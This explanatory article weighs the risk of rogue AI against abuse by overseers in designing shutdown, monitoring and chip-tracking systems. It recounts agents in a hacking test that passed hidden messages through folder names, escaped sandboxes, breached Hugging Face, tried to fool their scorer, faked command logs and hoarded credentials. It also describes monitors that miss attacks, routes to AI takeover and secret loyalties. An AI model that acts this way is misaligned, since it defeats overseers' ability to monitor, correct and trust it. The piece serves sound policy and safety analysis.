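# Rogue AI or abusive overseers: weighing the two risks when designing AI shutdown, surveillance and compute-tracking systems

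## What AI control infrastructure is and the two ways it can fail

AI control infrastructure is the set of technical and legal systems that let people halt, monitor or track advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and the chips it runs on. Examples include an emergency stop for a misbehaving program and a law that lets a minister close a data centre, the warehouse of computers where large AI systems run. Supporters of such systems fear that an AI may one day escape human control, while critics point out that anyone who can stop, watch or ration AI gains power over everyone who depends on it. Both fears can be justified at once, and a designer usually has to choose before knowing which danger is larger.

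Whoever operates a piece of control infrastructure is its overseer: a government, a company or an international body.

### Shutdown, surveillance and compute tracking

Shutdown systems stop an AI that is already running. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, operates one for its own agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves. It rebuilt its procedure after some of these agents escaped their controls in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), a second AI system now monitors the reasoning that an agent writes out and alerts staff when the agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

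Surveillance systems show who is using AI and for what. Many organisations rent their chips from cloud companies, and Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, suggest applying know-your-customer checks to these rentals. A government would require cloud companies to establish who is renting very large amounts of computing power and report to it, much as banks must establish who is opening an account. A cloud company can learn a fair amount without reading customers' data, since it already knows how many chips each customer uses, what type they are, and how much internet traffic they handle. Traffic helps show what the chips are being used for, because a cluster that serves the public has constant traffic, while one that is training a new model mostly reads data stored locally.

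Compute tracking follows the chips that supply "compute", the processing power used to train and run AI. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, but smugglers get around the restrictions. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one way to catch them. A trusted server at a known location sends a signal to a chip that is supposed to be in, say, Malaysia, and the chip returns a cryptographic proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay before the reply sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the Chip Security Act, a US bill of 2025, would require exporters to build security mechanisms of this general sort into their chips and to report evidence of diversion. The natural overseer is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the arm of the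 US Commerce Department that enforces export controls.

### Where an overseer can step in

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), maps the "intervention levels" at which somebody could interrupt an AI system. These range from chips, buildings and power supply to the software, accounts and network connections through which an AI acts on the world. Each level has an "intervention owner", whoever has the technical means to carry out a shutdown there. The owner is often someone other than the firm that made the AI.

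At every level, operators can act narrowly or broadly. A network operator can block a single internet address or cut the links between many. A data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. According to Axios, a product from the business software company Salesforce lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a customer company's entire account. Broad actions do more collateral damage, and Feldgoise and colleagues advise looking for the least disruptive action that will end the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial chatbot, blocking the criminal's access may be enough. An agent that has escaped without its deployer noticing may require infrastructure owners who have never worked together to take several broad actions at once.

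*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), lists the options in order, starting with the most precise and cheapest.

| Step | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer or deployer | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The AI holds accounts that no human knows about |
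| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, cannot be reached or is compromised |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, landlords of shared data centres | One overlooked path keeps the AI online |
| 6. Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the AI moves to computers abroad |

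Private firms hold nearly all of these controls. A government can act directly only on the last step, with the crudest tool, and must persuade or compel a company to do anything more precise. That explains why so many proposals concern legal powers to give orders, and why it matters so much who may give them.

### Why chips are the point of leverage

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument for governing AI through its hardware. Its premise is that the other ingredients of AI are easy to copy. Anyone can send data, algorithms or a finished model across the world in minutes and still have the original. Chips are physical objects, and four properties make them governable.

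AI chips are detectable, because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips in a large building that uses a great deal of power. They are excludable, because a supplier can withhold them from a particular buyer or take them back. They are also quantifiable, so a rule can set a numerical threshold. The 2023 US executive order on AI set one at 10²⁶ operations. Sastry and colleagues estimated that this much computing cost at least $100 million at the time, far more than any private individual, university laboratory or start-up could afford. Finally, the supply of chips is concentrated, with one Taiwanese company, TSMC, making over 90 per cent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS.

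The same scholars called compute governance "a double-edged sword" because it could serve safety but also infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes. Part of their worry is technical, since an intruder could seize a remote kill switch, and a central record of who computes what would attract thieves. Their larger worry is political, because companies may try to bend a regulator to their own ends, and states that centralise power have often used it to suppress dissent. It is hard to see how one could keep the benefits without the dangers, because the four properties do not depend on anyone's motives. If a safety agency can find every large cluster, so can a secret police force. If four or five firms supply the world, a government that wants to deny its opponents computing power needs to pressure only those firms.

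Control over chips also gives an overseer more influence over who builds the next frontier model than over a stray copy of the last one. Even the influence over training is limited, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability each year, and progress in splitting a training run across several sites would make the sites harder to spot. The more important limit for a shutdown system is that running a model takes far less compute than training it. As Colgan and colleagues observe, the places that could host an escaped system are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than the places that could have produced it.

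### One switch, two uses

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Most cases are minor, but people propose control infrastructure because of the risk of misaligned takeover, in which such systems gain lasting control over humanity. This emergency is unusual because nobody is in charge of the systems causing it. When a person misuses an AI or a product breaks, the authorities can order the owner to act.

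Abuse of oversight is an overseer's use of control infrastructure to gain, keep or extend illegitimate power. The overseer may have intended this from the start, or may have been captured, meaning that people who will abuse the infrastructure have taken control of the overseer. A shutdown order based on poor evidence but honest motives is a mistake, possibly an expensive one, but not abuse.

The power to shut down a data centre remotely shows how closely the two problems are linked. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026), put forward by the UK Labour MP Alex Sobel, would let a minister direct a data centre to shut down. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system there had caused or contributed to a security or operational compromise, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. Operators would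 have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and rehearse. Failing to do so would be a crime. The minister would have to report the reasons to Parliament within seven days of giving the direction.

Suppose a rogue system is running in a data centre outside London and copying itself elsewhere. The scheme helps because the minister needs no vote or warrant, the operator cannot stall, and the machines are shut down within the hour. Now suppose the same building hosts an opposition party's campaign software, and four days before an election the minister orders a shutdown, citing a cyberattack. The same powers would let the minister disrupt the party's campaign. The party can complain, and Parliament will hear the minister's reasons within the week, but only after the polls have closed. The minister might not even need to give the order, because an operator who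 knows that the power exists has a reason to drop an unwelcome customer quietly. Sobel includes safeguards. The definition of catastrophic risk is demanding, and an operator can ask the High Court to cancel enforcement measures and award compensation. But these safeguards mostly take effect after the shutdown, because waiting for them would make it too slow to stop a rogue system.

Coercion between countries is even easier to picture. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, an August 2025 statement by NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, compares a remotely disabled chip to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. NVIDIA has sales to protect, and it was responding to an accusation by China's internet regulator that NVIDIA's chips already contained kill switches and tracking functions, as reported in heise online's *Nvidia's response to China*. Still, the accusation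 illustrates how a rival state regards a switch that someone else controls.

### Too weak to stop an AI, strong enough to abuse

Control infrastructure can fail by being too weak to stop an AI or by being strong enough for an overseer to abuse. Events in the United States provided evidence of both within a five-month period in 2026.

Control infrastructure can be too weak to work. Colgan and colleagues found that if American officials needed to stop an escaped AI system today by cutting its electricity, neither federal nor state authorities could lawfully do so quickly. Officials might not be able to locate the machines, their legal powers are uncertain, and in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Controls higher on the ladder can fail too. According to Axios, Anthropic reported that in tests of its Claude Opus 4.6 model,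 the company's automated monitor missed the same 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

A June order to Anthropic is evidence of how strong AI control infrastructure can be. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Public access to Fable 5 returned 18 days later. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter ordering the suspension contained no specific details of the security concern.

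Whether this was abuse is still disputed. The government said a trusted partner had shown that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and obtain something close to a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic said the technique exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The Pentagon had already blacklisted the company that year in a dispute over military uses of its models, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other firms. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible but the facts unclear. The unclear facts are the more troubling problem for a designer, because outsiders could not tell whether the government's action was a safety measure or a punishment.

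Together, the two episodes show that one country's system can have both defects at once. The June order worked because Anthropic obeys the law. An escaped AI would not, and the same government had no quick and lawful way to shut one down. A measure can add a good deal to a government's power over people and very little to its power over AI.

### Who fears what

Those who fear rogue AI most include campaigners such as ControlAI, which worked with Sobel on the British clause, and the American congressman Ted Lieu, whose AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) argues that models get better at escaping their controls as they become more capable. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier,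 2026) cites a poll suggesting that the worry extends well beyond specialists, with six in ten American adults seeing at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity. People who hold this view consider failing to build a switch the worse mistake, because nobody can install one after losing control.

Libertarians and civil-liberties advocates tend to fear the overseers more. A Cato Institute (2026) commentary argues that the June order breaches the rule of law, which requires that people can know in advance the rules that bind them. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) points out that the administration had formally rejected any licensing requirement for new models, and argues that this rejection is worthless if officials can restrict a model after release whenever they feel "spooked". Some who share this fear would rather pursue d/acc (defensive or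 decentralized acceleration), which means speeding up technologies that favour defence and need no central authority.

Others fear both risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote days before the June order that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, and in the same essay asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, wants a statutory review agency with emergency powers, strict deadlines and judicial review. To those who expect such an agency to fall into the wrong hands, he answers that officials have the power even without it. In June they used export law, behind closed doors. This is a serious argument, but it is strongest where a new law would restrain crude powers the government already has, and weaker where a measure would give officials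 new powers, such as a switch inside every chip.

### The four quantities to estimate

Someone who has to judge a particular measure, say a remote off switch for large data centres, needs four estimates.

1. **The chance of misaligned takeover without the measure.** This sets the most that any safeguard could achieve.
2. **How far the measure cuts that chance.** If the chance is 10 per cent and the switch would prevent one takeover in twenty, the benefit is half a percentage point. A switch that backup generators can defeat may prevent almost none, however great the danger.
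3. **How much the measure adds to the chance of lasting abuse.** Only the addition counts. Where a government can already close any company it dislikes, a new switch may add little, and a well-drafted law might even reduce the risk. "Lasting" matters too, because courts and elections can undo an 18-day shutdown but may never get the chance to undo a seizure of power.
4. **How bad each outcome would be.** Human extinction and a dictatorship that falls after thirty years are both catastrophes, but they are not the same size, and a dictatorship that never falls lies somewhere between them or, on some views, close to extinction.

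## Estimating the risk of a rogue AI and how far a shutdown system would reduce it

No AI has ever taken over, so estimates of the chance of a takeover have to rely on arguments about how AI systems would behave, incidents that resemble the early part of a takeover, and expert judgement. The effect of a shutdown system is a little easier to estimate, because one can assess separately how often each part would work.

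### Why an AI might seek power

The main argument for expecting an AI to go rogue applies even if the AI is not conscious or hostile. Suppose a company gives an AI agent a goal that takes many steps, such as raising the returns of an investment fund. Whatever its goal, the agent will do better if it keeps running, has more money and computing power, and faces no interference. If imprecise training has given it a goal slightly different from the one its developers intended, it has a reason to resist correction, because correction would stop it from pursuing its current goal. If it is also better than people at planning, hacking and persuasion, it may succeed in taking control, and it would have the same reason to keep it.

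*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects some early statements of this idea. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that resources humans now use could serve most goals, so an AI that did not care about us either way might wipe us out while pursuing something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that people depend on many local resources to survive, so an AI that took them could easily cause human extinction as a side effect.

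A critic can accept that power is useful for most goals and still deny that an AI would seek it, because seizing power is difficult and risky, and an agent with a small task gains little from it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats the argument in Joseph Carlsmith's well-known 2022 analysis of power-seeking as conditional. Whether extra resources or continued operation are useful to a system depends on its objective and constraints, so the argument does not show that every capable AI must seek power or resist being stopped. The usual reply is that the conditions that make them useful are becoming more common. Customers want agents that work for days without help and do not give up easily, so developers have a commercial reason to train for persistence.

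Critics also object that the path from a misbehaving program to a lasting takeover is very long. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step needs its own evidence. People live all over the planet in very different circumstances, so an argument for extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. This objection is strong against extinction but weaker against takeover, because people could survive a takeover. Governments and companies might hand over one decision after another to AI until they had no realistic way to take them back. An off switch does little against such a gradual handover, because nobody ever sees an emergency.

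A third doubt is whether real AI systems would behave as the argument assumes. Today's models learn from human writing, and developers train them to follow instructions and respect limits. They may be too inconsistent, or too decent, to seek power single-mindedly. An incident in July 2026 gave both sides some evidence.

### How OpenAI's models came to attack Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, but could fetch software from a shared internal service called Artifactory. Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and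 that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

The agents rarely gave up. On July 8, one of them began leaving messages for the others in the names of folders it created in Artifactory. Staff from METR, which independently evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI examining what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI found that the agents used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet, picked up 14 publicly exposed Hugging Face user credentials, and got into Hugging Face's production systems. They downloaded four private code repositories.

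The agents did all this to pass a test. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they expected the automatic scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag by cheating, so they set out to fool it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check transcripts for cheating, so the attack gained them nothing.

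80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that most of the agents, including those coordinating the rest, stopped all at once in the early hours of July 12. Nobody had decided to stop them, and the reasons remain unknown. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. Meanwhile, agents in a separate test run found keys that the first group had left behind and used them to gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters. This set off an alarm, which led OpenAI to discover the whole incident on July 19.

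OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said it should never have happened. The company had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to measure what they could do, and had not connected these tests to the monitors that read agents' reasoning. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software used in its public products, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. It quarantined the main model responsible and paused some of its training. The incident prompted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act in Congress.

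The most important detail for the power-seeking argument is that the agents had modest goals. Each was supposed to pass one test, yet OpenAI found that some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. Agents also studied how to falsify their own records, and in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, they made it look as if they were running one command while running another. These findings should make designers less confident that small goals keep an AI harmless.

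The incident is much weaker evidence that such agents would try to take over. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". They were trying to deceive a scoring program. Some agents read the message board, judged the activity unethical and left. Others got in each other's way. The hundredfold reduction suggests that ordinary safeguards matter a great deal. However, this is OpenAI's own finding, and its agreement with the outside investigators did not cover judging its safeguards.

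Another investigator, Ajeya Cotra, drew the more alarming conclusion that the agents had come more than halfway to a complete takeover, Platformer reported. That distance is hard to measure. To take over, agents would still have to keep a hidden operation running for a long time and gain control of things that people cannot do without. We cannot tell from one week of cheating on a test whether those steps are far harder than breaking into a company or whether AI will soon be good at them. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that OpenAI had disclosed another lapse only a day earlier, in which an unreleased model escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

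### What people say when asked for a probability

The best-known figures come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. It asked about outcomes like human extinction in four different wordings, three of which produced a median answer of 5 per cent and one 10 per cent, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The survey was still the benchmark in November 2026, when *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared the answers of 241 AI models with it. A newer survey of AI researchers, reported the same month in Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), found that more than half favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, but a designer cannot turn that preference into a probability.

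Other figures come from smaller groups and individuals. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered an adapted version of the 2023 question. In September 2026, researchers at two leading AI companies gave estimates, reported in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* and The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

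| Who answered | Event, with the horizon where one was reported | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Audience at a Harvard event, before it began | Nearly the same | Median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% |
| An Anthropic safety researcher, 2026 | AI kills all humans in the next ten years | More than 10% |
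| Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, 2026 | AI leads to human extinction | At least 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate and AI pioneer | Humanity dies out after losing control of superintelligent AI | 50% |
| 241 AI models, 2026 | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | 10% |

Some of the most alarming statements contain no number. According to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, saw "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" in September 2026. Christiano went further at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, describing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. "High" might mean 15 per cent or 60 per cent. The three-year timeframe is more useful to a designer, because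 if Christiano is right, a shutdown switch that takes five years to build will come too late.

### Why the numbers differ so much

People disagree partly because they are estimating different outcomes. Extinction is a narrower outcome than disempowerment, and both are much narrower than an AI temporarily escaping human control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* found that its respondents were "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. If that phrase is read loosely, OpenAI's agents operated outside human control in July.

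Two risk estimates can look similar but differ greatly if they cover different periods. One wording in the 2023 survey asked about the next hundred years, and the median answer was also 5 per cent. If the danger stayed the same every year, that would be about 0.5 per cent over ten years. The Anthropic researcher's 10 per cent over ten years would then be about twenty times the survey's figure, although it looks like only twice. The danger probably does not stay constant, so the conversion is rough, but it is better than comparing the two figures directly.

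Estimates also depend on who is asked. People who attend an event about AI destroying humanity are likely to be worried about it already, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists this self-selection among the likely reasons for its high figures. Researchers as a group are less worried. In a University College London poll of more than 4,200 of them, reported by Tech Brew (2025), 54 per cent saw more benefits than risks in AI and only 9 per cent saw more risks. A researcher can, however, expect AI to do more good than harm and still see a 5 per cent chance of disaster.

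The wording of a survey question can also affect the answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the 2023 survey framed its questions. People who estimate this risk also don't get regular feedback, as weather forecasters do, so someone who says 2 per cent and someone who says 40 per cent can both go on for years without learning who was closer. Asking AI models does not solve this problem, because they were trained on human writing, probably including these surveys.

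### What a designer can do with the range

Taking a median of all these figures would mix up different questions, so it is better to adjust them first. The estimate should cover the working life of the measure, so for a switch that will be obsolete in ten years, it should give the chance of takeover in those ten years. It should also leave out disasters that people cause with AI, such as a war or an engineered disease, because a system for stopping rogue AI may do nothing about them. This second adjustment may be small, since almost all of the 241 models gave loss of control as the most likely cause, but their answers are weak evidence.

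A less obvious correction raises the estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent has presumably assumed that governments and companies will take some precautions, perhaps including the shutdown system itself, but the designer needs to know the risk without that system.

It is still reasonable not to know the risk of a rogue AI, and a designer can work with that by trying several values, say 1, 10 and 30 per cent. If the measure looks worthwhile at all three, the designer doesn't need to settle the argument about the risk. If it looks worthwhile at 10 per cent but not at 1, the designer can look for the point at which the answer changes. If that point is 4 per cent, for example, judging whether the risk is above or below it is easier than naming the right figure. The designer also has to apply this method to the danger from overseers. Few people have estimated both risks, though the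 researcher Tom Davidson has.

### How often would a shutdown work?

A shutdown system prevents a takeover only if someone notices the danger in time, if the authorities can then find the system and order it to stop, and if the stop works. Suppose the chance of noticing in time is 0.6. Given that, the chance of finding the system and getting an order out is 0.7, and given both, the chance that the stop works is 0.5. These numbers are purely illustrative. The system as a whole would then prevent about a fifth of takeovers:

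0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21

If the chance of takeover without the switch is 10 per cent, the switch lowers it by 2.1 percentage points, to 7.9 per cent. At 1 per cent the reduction is 0.21 points, and at 30 per cent it is 6.3. Perfect detection would raise the share of the risk removed from 0.21 to 0.35, perfect location and ordering would raise it to 0.30, and a stop that always worked would raise it to 0.42. In this example, the designer should therefore spend money on improving the stop first.

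The July incident offers some discouraging evidence about detection. In late May, an OpenAI team had already seen an agent using a message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI, its staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test that was using Artifactory as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. The break-in at Hugging Face was from July 11 to 13, but OpenAI did not notice it until an alarm on July 19. The company says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but staff did not understand what the June alert meant.

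Detection will be harder if the AI also does the checking. METR's investigators had too many transcripts to read, so they used an OpenAI model to analyse them. Platformer reported that they could not rule out that the model had lied to them, and were not confident they would have noticed.

In July, OpenAI could easily find the machines because it owned them, but stopping the behaviour was harder. On July 5 the company took the compromised Artifactory service offline, then blocked the routes it knew the agents had used. It resumed testing on July 7, and a day later agents had a new message board and a new way onto the internet. OpenAI had closed particular security holes but left the same model running. A stop may therefore appear to work and then fail within days.

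Estimating the three chances from ordinary incidents can make a shutdown switch look more effective than it is. Suppose half of all escaped systems are clumsy, with chances of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 at the three steps, and half are skilled, with chances of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The averages are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, as before, but a shutdown would stop about 65 per cent of the clumsy systems and only 3 per cent of the skilled ones. If nine out of ten takeovers would come from skilled systems, the switch prevents about 9 per cent of takeovers, less than half the 21 per cent implied by the averages. A designer should therefore judge the switch by how it would perform against systems that could actually take over, because drills against weak ones will overstate its effectiveness.

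### Could the authorities cut the power?

The October 2026 Brown University study by Colgan and colleagues examines cutting the electricity, the last resort in their series of escalating responses. They chose a scenario with a moderately dangerous system on identifiable machines, because officials facing an obvious threat to civilisation might quickly disregard the legal obstacles.

In their scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses an advanced model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new credentials for itself, so nobody has a full list of what it can reach, and it starts extracting payments that look like consulting fees. The firm sees nothing wrong because the agent feeds it false logs. The original developer cannot help because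 its licence gives it no control over the adapted agent or the hardware.

At this point, officials might want to order the power cut. The study identifies five ways in which such an order could fail today. For example, the machines are hard to find and legal powers are unclear. Backup supplies, which have already kept data centres running through two grid disconnections, would also keep a rogue AI running.

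No American authority could lawfully cut the power fast enough, so if the companies involved would not act voluntarily, the realistic option would be to go through the courts, with a grid shutdown as a weak fallback at best. Colgan and colleagues also criticise current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop an AI and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. In the calculation above, such proposals improve the second number but not the third.

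Cutting off electricity becomes relevant only after gentler controls have failed, perhaps because the developer is unwilling or unable to act, the AI has turned the monitoring against its owners, or nobody can agree in time that there is an emergency. Colgan and colleagues warn against treating the failure of all these controls at once as very bad luck, because a capable AI would try to cause it by deceiving or pressuring the people in charge. Multiplying the separate chances of failure will therefore make the system look much safer than it is.

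The study covers only American law, leaves out controls built into the models themselves, and assumes that an agent cannot quickly set itself up elsewhere. If an agent could move faster than officials could find it and order a shutdown, the shutdown would probably fail even with perfect laws.

### The case for switches that only buy time

Supporters of a shutdown system can accept most of this and still want one. A switch that fails against a very capable AI may work against an earlier, clumsier one, and stopping the earlier AI gives people time to learn from it. OpenAI's agents were not very stealthy, and in early July they used Artifactory so heavily that it crashed. Hugging Face's lockout on July 13 came too late to prevent the break-in, but it did end the agents' access.

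Combining several weak controls can also stop more takeovers. Two systems that each stop 21 per cent of takeovers would together stop about 38 per cent if they fail independently. Their failures often will not be independent, for the reason Colgan and colleagues give, but a designer can make shared failures less likely. For example, a monitor run by the developer and a network block run by another company do not share staff, passwords or software, so an AI would have to defeat each separately.

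In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow the automation of AI research. Slowing this automation would in some ways be easier than catching an escaped system, because the companies and their large training clusters are easier to find than a stray copy.

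Delay helps only if people use the time well. An extra six months may permanently lower the chance of takeover if developers fix the flaw that caused the alarm, but restarting the same model only postpones the danger. A designer who counts delay as a benefit should therefore say what will happen during it and who can prevent a restart. One signatory of *Pacing the Frontier* said that a bad implementation "can make things worse".

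## Estimating the chance that overseers abuse the system

The designer of a shutdown, surveillance or compute-tracking system needs to estimate how much that system would add to the risk of AI-assisted tyranny. Most published work concerns the general risk, which includes ways of seizing power that don't depend on such systems. For example, a president could become a dictator without a shutdown switch if robots that obeyed only the president had replaced most of the army. The published work is still the place to start, because it shows what a would-be dictator lacks, and so what an off switch or a register of chips might provide.

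### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

In an AI-enabled coup, a person or small group uses AI to seize illegitimate power over a state. Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy, points out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, civil servants can stall and workers can strike. AI that could do all their jobs would remove those checks. Forethought describes three ways to exploit this, all of which need AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025.

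The most overt route to abuse is a workforce of AI systems loyal to one leader. A head of state often formally commands the armed forces, so requiring military robots to obey the president would sound reasonable. Engineers might train the robots to follow both the law and the president without deciding which takes priority when they conflict. The robots would then sometimes carry out illegal orders that human soldiers would have refused. AI systems in government offices could help the same leader with surveillance, censorship and propaganda.

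A company executive would be more likely to use secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions in an AI system to serve a particular person or group. The chief executive could replace the firm's engineers with obedient AI systems and order them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to its successors. Those successors would eventually help to design or run military systems. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, described some obstacles to this plan in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with Daniel Filan. Someone who had kept a copy of the model might expose the loyalty years later with a better test. An automated army would also contain hundreds of specialised systems, and the plotters would need to control enough of them.

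The remaining route is exclusive access, in which a few executives or officials keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons, while everyone who might resist has much weaker AI. This can happen without any hidden flaw in the AI. Companies already use new models internally before releasing them, and once AI speeds up AI research, delaying a release by a few months could make the internal models far more capable than the public ones.

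Plotters may not need the support of most of the army, with or without AI. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which describes a military coup as a contest over expectations. Soldiers want to be on the winning side, so plotters capture radio stations and announce that they have already won. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed if a tenth of an automated force were secretly loyal to the plotters and the rest did nothing in a crisis. An overseer who could use control infrastructure to silence opponents for a few hours, while everyone was deciding whom to obey, might therefore gain an advantage that lasted far longer.

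### How control infrastructure could help an abuser

An overseer who can shut down a data centre can gain a great deal by threatening to do so. A company that depends on the data centre might hand over records or remove a safeguard. For example, an official who wanted obedient military AI could tell the supplier that its safety inspection will go badly unless it deletes the rules that make its models refuse illegal orders. Successful threats are hard to detect because they leave no shutdown order for an auditor to check.

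Overseers can also abuse the system in a less visible way, by exempting their allies. Suppose a government orders developers to pause work on AI above a certain level of ability but exempts one project run by the president's supporters. That project would then have exclusive access to the most capable AI, even if the danger behind the pause were real and the government were honest about it. Anyone assessing such a power should therefore examine who can grant exemptions as closely as who can order the pause.

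Control over chips would also let an overseer deny compute to rivals. Forethought warns that a leading AI project could extend a temporary lead by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on its competitors or sabotaging them. Tracking would show where the competitors' chips were, and a remote switch could shut them down. Besides AI companies, the rivals could include a newspaper, an opposition party or a regional government that relied on AI.

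Finally, an overseer could watch users. Records of who rents large amounts of computing power might show which campaign was building a new tool or which journalists were analysing a leak. They might also reveal which outside experts were testing a government model for secret loyalties, the people a plotter would most want to find. Even incomplete records would help an overseer choose whom to investigate.

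Not every measure makes all four kinds of abuse easier. A system that only verifies the location of chips cannot stop a running machine, though it might help an official decide whose next shipment to block. An off switch that gathers no data about customers is of little use for surveillance. A designer should therefore estimate the added risk of each measure separately, then consider whether two measures that look harmless on their own would be dangerous together.

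### Estimates of the general risk

In August 2025, Filan asked Davidson how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States. Davidson answered about 10 per cent, called the number "very made up", and gave a similar figure for AI takeover. He did not give a time period. Even if the two are about equally likely, whether rule by a human tyrant would be better or worse than rule by AI is a separate question.

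Davidson's reasoning is more useful than his number. He considers some of the conditions for a coup fairly likely: a handful of companies will probably develop superintelligent AI, there are few effective checks on their chief executives, and a government that tried could gain a lot of control over how people use the AI. He also expects company leaders to use AI to increase their own influence a little, citing Elon Musk's changes to the chatbot Grok as an example. He is less sure that a leader would take an outrageous step such as building a secret loyalty into the AI, or that the plan would work.

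He summarised this as perhaps two uncertain steps with a 40 per cent chance each. Multiplying them gives 16 per cent, not 10:

0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

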